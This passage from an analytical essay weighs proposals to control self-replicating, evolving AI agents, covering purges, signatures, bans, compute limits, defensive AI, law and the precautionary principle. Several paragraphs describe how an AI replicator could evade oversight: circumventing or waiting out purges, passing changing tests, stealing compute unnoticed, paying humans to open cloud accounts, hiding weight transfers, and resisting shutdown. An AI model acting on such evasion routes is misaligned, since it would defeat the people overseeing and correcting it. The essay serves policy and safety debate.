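The larger problem with Boudry's comparison is that an AI replicator's hosts would be computers, not people. It needs people to maintain the computers and supply the power. As long as that remains true, selection should work against replicators that harm people badly enough to disrupt either. If it stopped being true, people would be more like bystanders. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues use the example of cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. The cyanobacteria didn't depend on the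 organisms they poisoned, so killing them didn't hinder the cyanobacteria's own reproduction.

### If the replicator can plan

The purges in the table acted on evasive copies that already existed. If evasion came only from random errors, there might not be any such copies. At odds of one in a million per copy, a population of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. But *Evolving AI* (The NESS, 2026) points out that AI systems that vary by design need not rely on chance. A system that could find out how a purge worked might devise a way around it beforehand, or stay inactive until the purge was over.

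The NESS also wonders whether isolating such systems during testing would be enough. Avida's organisms passed their tests without planning to, but a system that could plan might pass even if the testers kept changing the tests.

Malware has always relied on people to plan for it. They work at human speed, and when the police arrest a virus's author, the virus usually stops improving. An AI replicator that could revise its own code would have no separate author to arrest. But it would need a model capable of those revisions, and copies of such a model are easier to find than copies of a worm that fits in a few hundred bytes.

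Boudry sees only one route from feral AI to human extinction, a "fast takeoff" in which an AI system with a slight advantage improves itself so rapidly that it wins before anyone can respond. He finds this implausible because arms races in nature rarely end in a permanent victory. But few of those races involved an opponent that could plan. In a footnote, he acknowledges the main exception, which is that our ancestors hunted several species of large animal to extinction. He argues that those animals were no match for people, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI.

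That is a reasonable answer if the domesticated systems are about as capable as the feral ones and stay on people's side. It is a weaker answer to fears of serious harm short of extinction, because such harm wouldn't require a fast takeoff.

### What the controls would have to detect

Müller and colleagues want to restrict replication, trace model variants as if they were genetic material, and change the selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to The Brighter Side of News, their proposals include licences, audits, checks on where adapters and merged models came from, and human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself. Above all, they want central human control over AI reproduction, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN press release.

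Complete control would require detecting every copy. That is possible inside one company, but elsewhere a transfer of model weights can look like any other large file transfer, particularly if it is encrypted. Rana and Singh propose narrower requirements for releasing powerful agents. An agent should not be able to acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised, and it should pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. They would also require each variant to carry a revocable digital signature.

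Signatures would make detection easier, because a data centre could refuse to run anything unsigned instead of having to recognise what was dangerous. They wouldn't help on computers whose owners didn't check them, which could still run the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would be simpler, and Boudry endorses it too. To enforce it, the authorities would have to find out who had released an agent and show that it copied itself without permission. The law would have to define self-replication carefully, because ordinary online services start extra copies of their software whenever demand rises. Boudry expects somebody to release such an agent eventually, by accident or on purpose, but a ban could still make releases rarer. If each release had a 5% chance of establishing a lasting population, the chance of at least one such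 population would be 64% after twenty releases and 10% after two.

Limits on computing power would target the replicator's largest known expense. A reader of Boudry's blog observed that every processor has an owner who wants it for something else, so a feral AI would constantly have to steal computing time unnoticed. To enforce these limits, owners would need to spot unexplained use of their chips, and cloud companies would need to identify customers who were not what they claimed to be. But an agent with money could pay a person to open a cloud account, and rules aimed at very large purchases of computing power would miss a copy that needed only one or two chips.

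Boudry's preferred defence is to have "docile and fully domesticated AIs" hunt down the feral ones. The idea dates back to the first computer worms. In the early 1970s, Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at the American company BBN, made a version of an experimental program called Creeper that copied itself between computers, and a program called Reaper was designed to delete it. In 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix, but Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

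Defensive AI would have to tell feral agents from legitimate ones, which is hard when feral agents are rare. If 100 agents in a million were feral, a detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 10,100 agents, of which only 99 would be feral. Deleting every flagged agent would do far more damage than the feral agents might.

Defenses can also create new vulnerabilities. The Witty worm spread through a flaw in security products, so it infected computers whose owners had taken precautions. If defensive and feral agents ran on the same model, a trick that worked on one might work on the other.

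### What laws and policies cover

American law has dealt with self-copying programs since the Morris worm. Its creator, Robert Morris, received the first felony conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and in 1991 an appeals court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove he had meant to cause a loss. But his offence was gaining access to computers without authorisation, and it is less clear what offence anyone would commit if an AI agent copied itself onto computers it had paid for.

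The European Union's AI Act lists self-replication among the risks that general-purpose models may pose, but only in a recital, which explains the law without imposing duties. The binding rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but set no specific limit on copying. Rana and Singh object that current frameworks focus on factors such as intended use, capability and human oversight, which can't be used to tell when a single system has become a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection.

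California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report several kinds of incident, including a loss of control over a model if it kills or injures someone. An agent that quietly copied itself to a rented server wouldn't meet that description.

International statements are more explicit but not binding. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union named replication without human approval as one way AI might escape oversight. Two months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing had called for a red line against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and help. The Flemish academy of sciences and arts, to which Steels belongs, wants strict and full human control over the self-replication of AI agents (KVAB, 2026).

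Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their safety rules in the opposite direction. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a report by Guidelight AI Standards, which found that few leading developers had published plans for shutting down a model that resisted control. Developers may have private plans, but outsiders can't check whether those would work.

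### The dispute over precaution

Müller and colleagues defend early regulation with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat. Experts disagree about how dangerous evolvable AI is, but some think it could cause society to collapse. Müller and colleagues argue that policy should address the worst outcome in that range. They add that clear signs of danger may come too late, because AI companies disclose little and progress in AI can accelerate itself.

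They also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks, who come from different fields, share the intuition that regulation is urgent. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read Hendrycks's work and base part of their argument on it.

Boudry replies that the precautionary principle accounts for the harm a technology might do but not the harm of going without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from air pollution, and for delays to Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. In 2021, Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, though the disease itself caused far more.

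Boudry doesn't claim that fears about AI are as exaggerated as those were. He acknowledges that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks. Boudry writes that if the most worried experts are right, no benefit would justify the gamble. He still doubts whether machine learning experts know enough psychology and biology to judge what an AI system would want. That is a fair question to ask about computer scientists, but Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists.

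The Rio wording is also more modest than Müller and colleagues' use of it. It calls for cost-effective measures, so somebody has to compare costs, whereas planning for the worst outcome could justify almost any expense. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a ban that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the annual risk by one in 10,000. Central control over all AI copying might cost $100 billion a year in lost uses of open models, and it would have to cut the annual risk by one in 100 to pay for itself. A person could therefore reject the precautionary principle and still support the ban, as Boudry does. The case for complete central control depends much more on how likely the catastrophe is, and neither side has estimated that.
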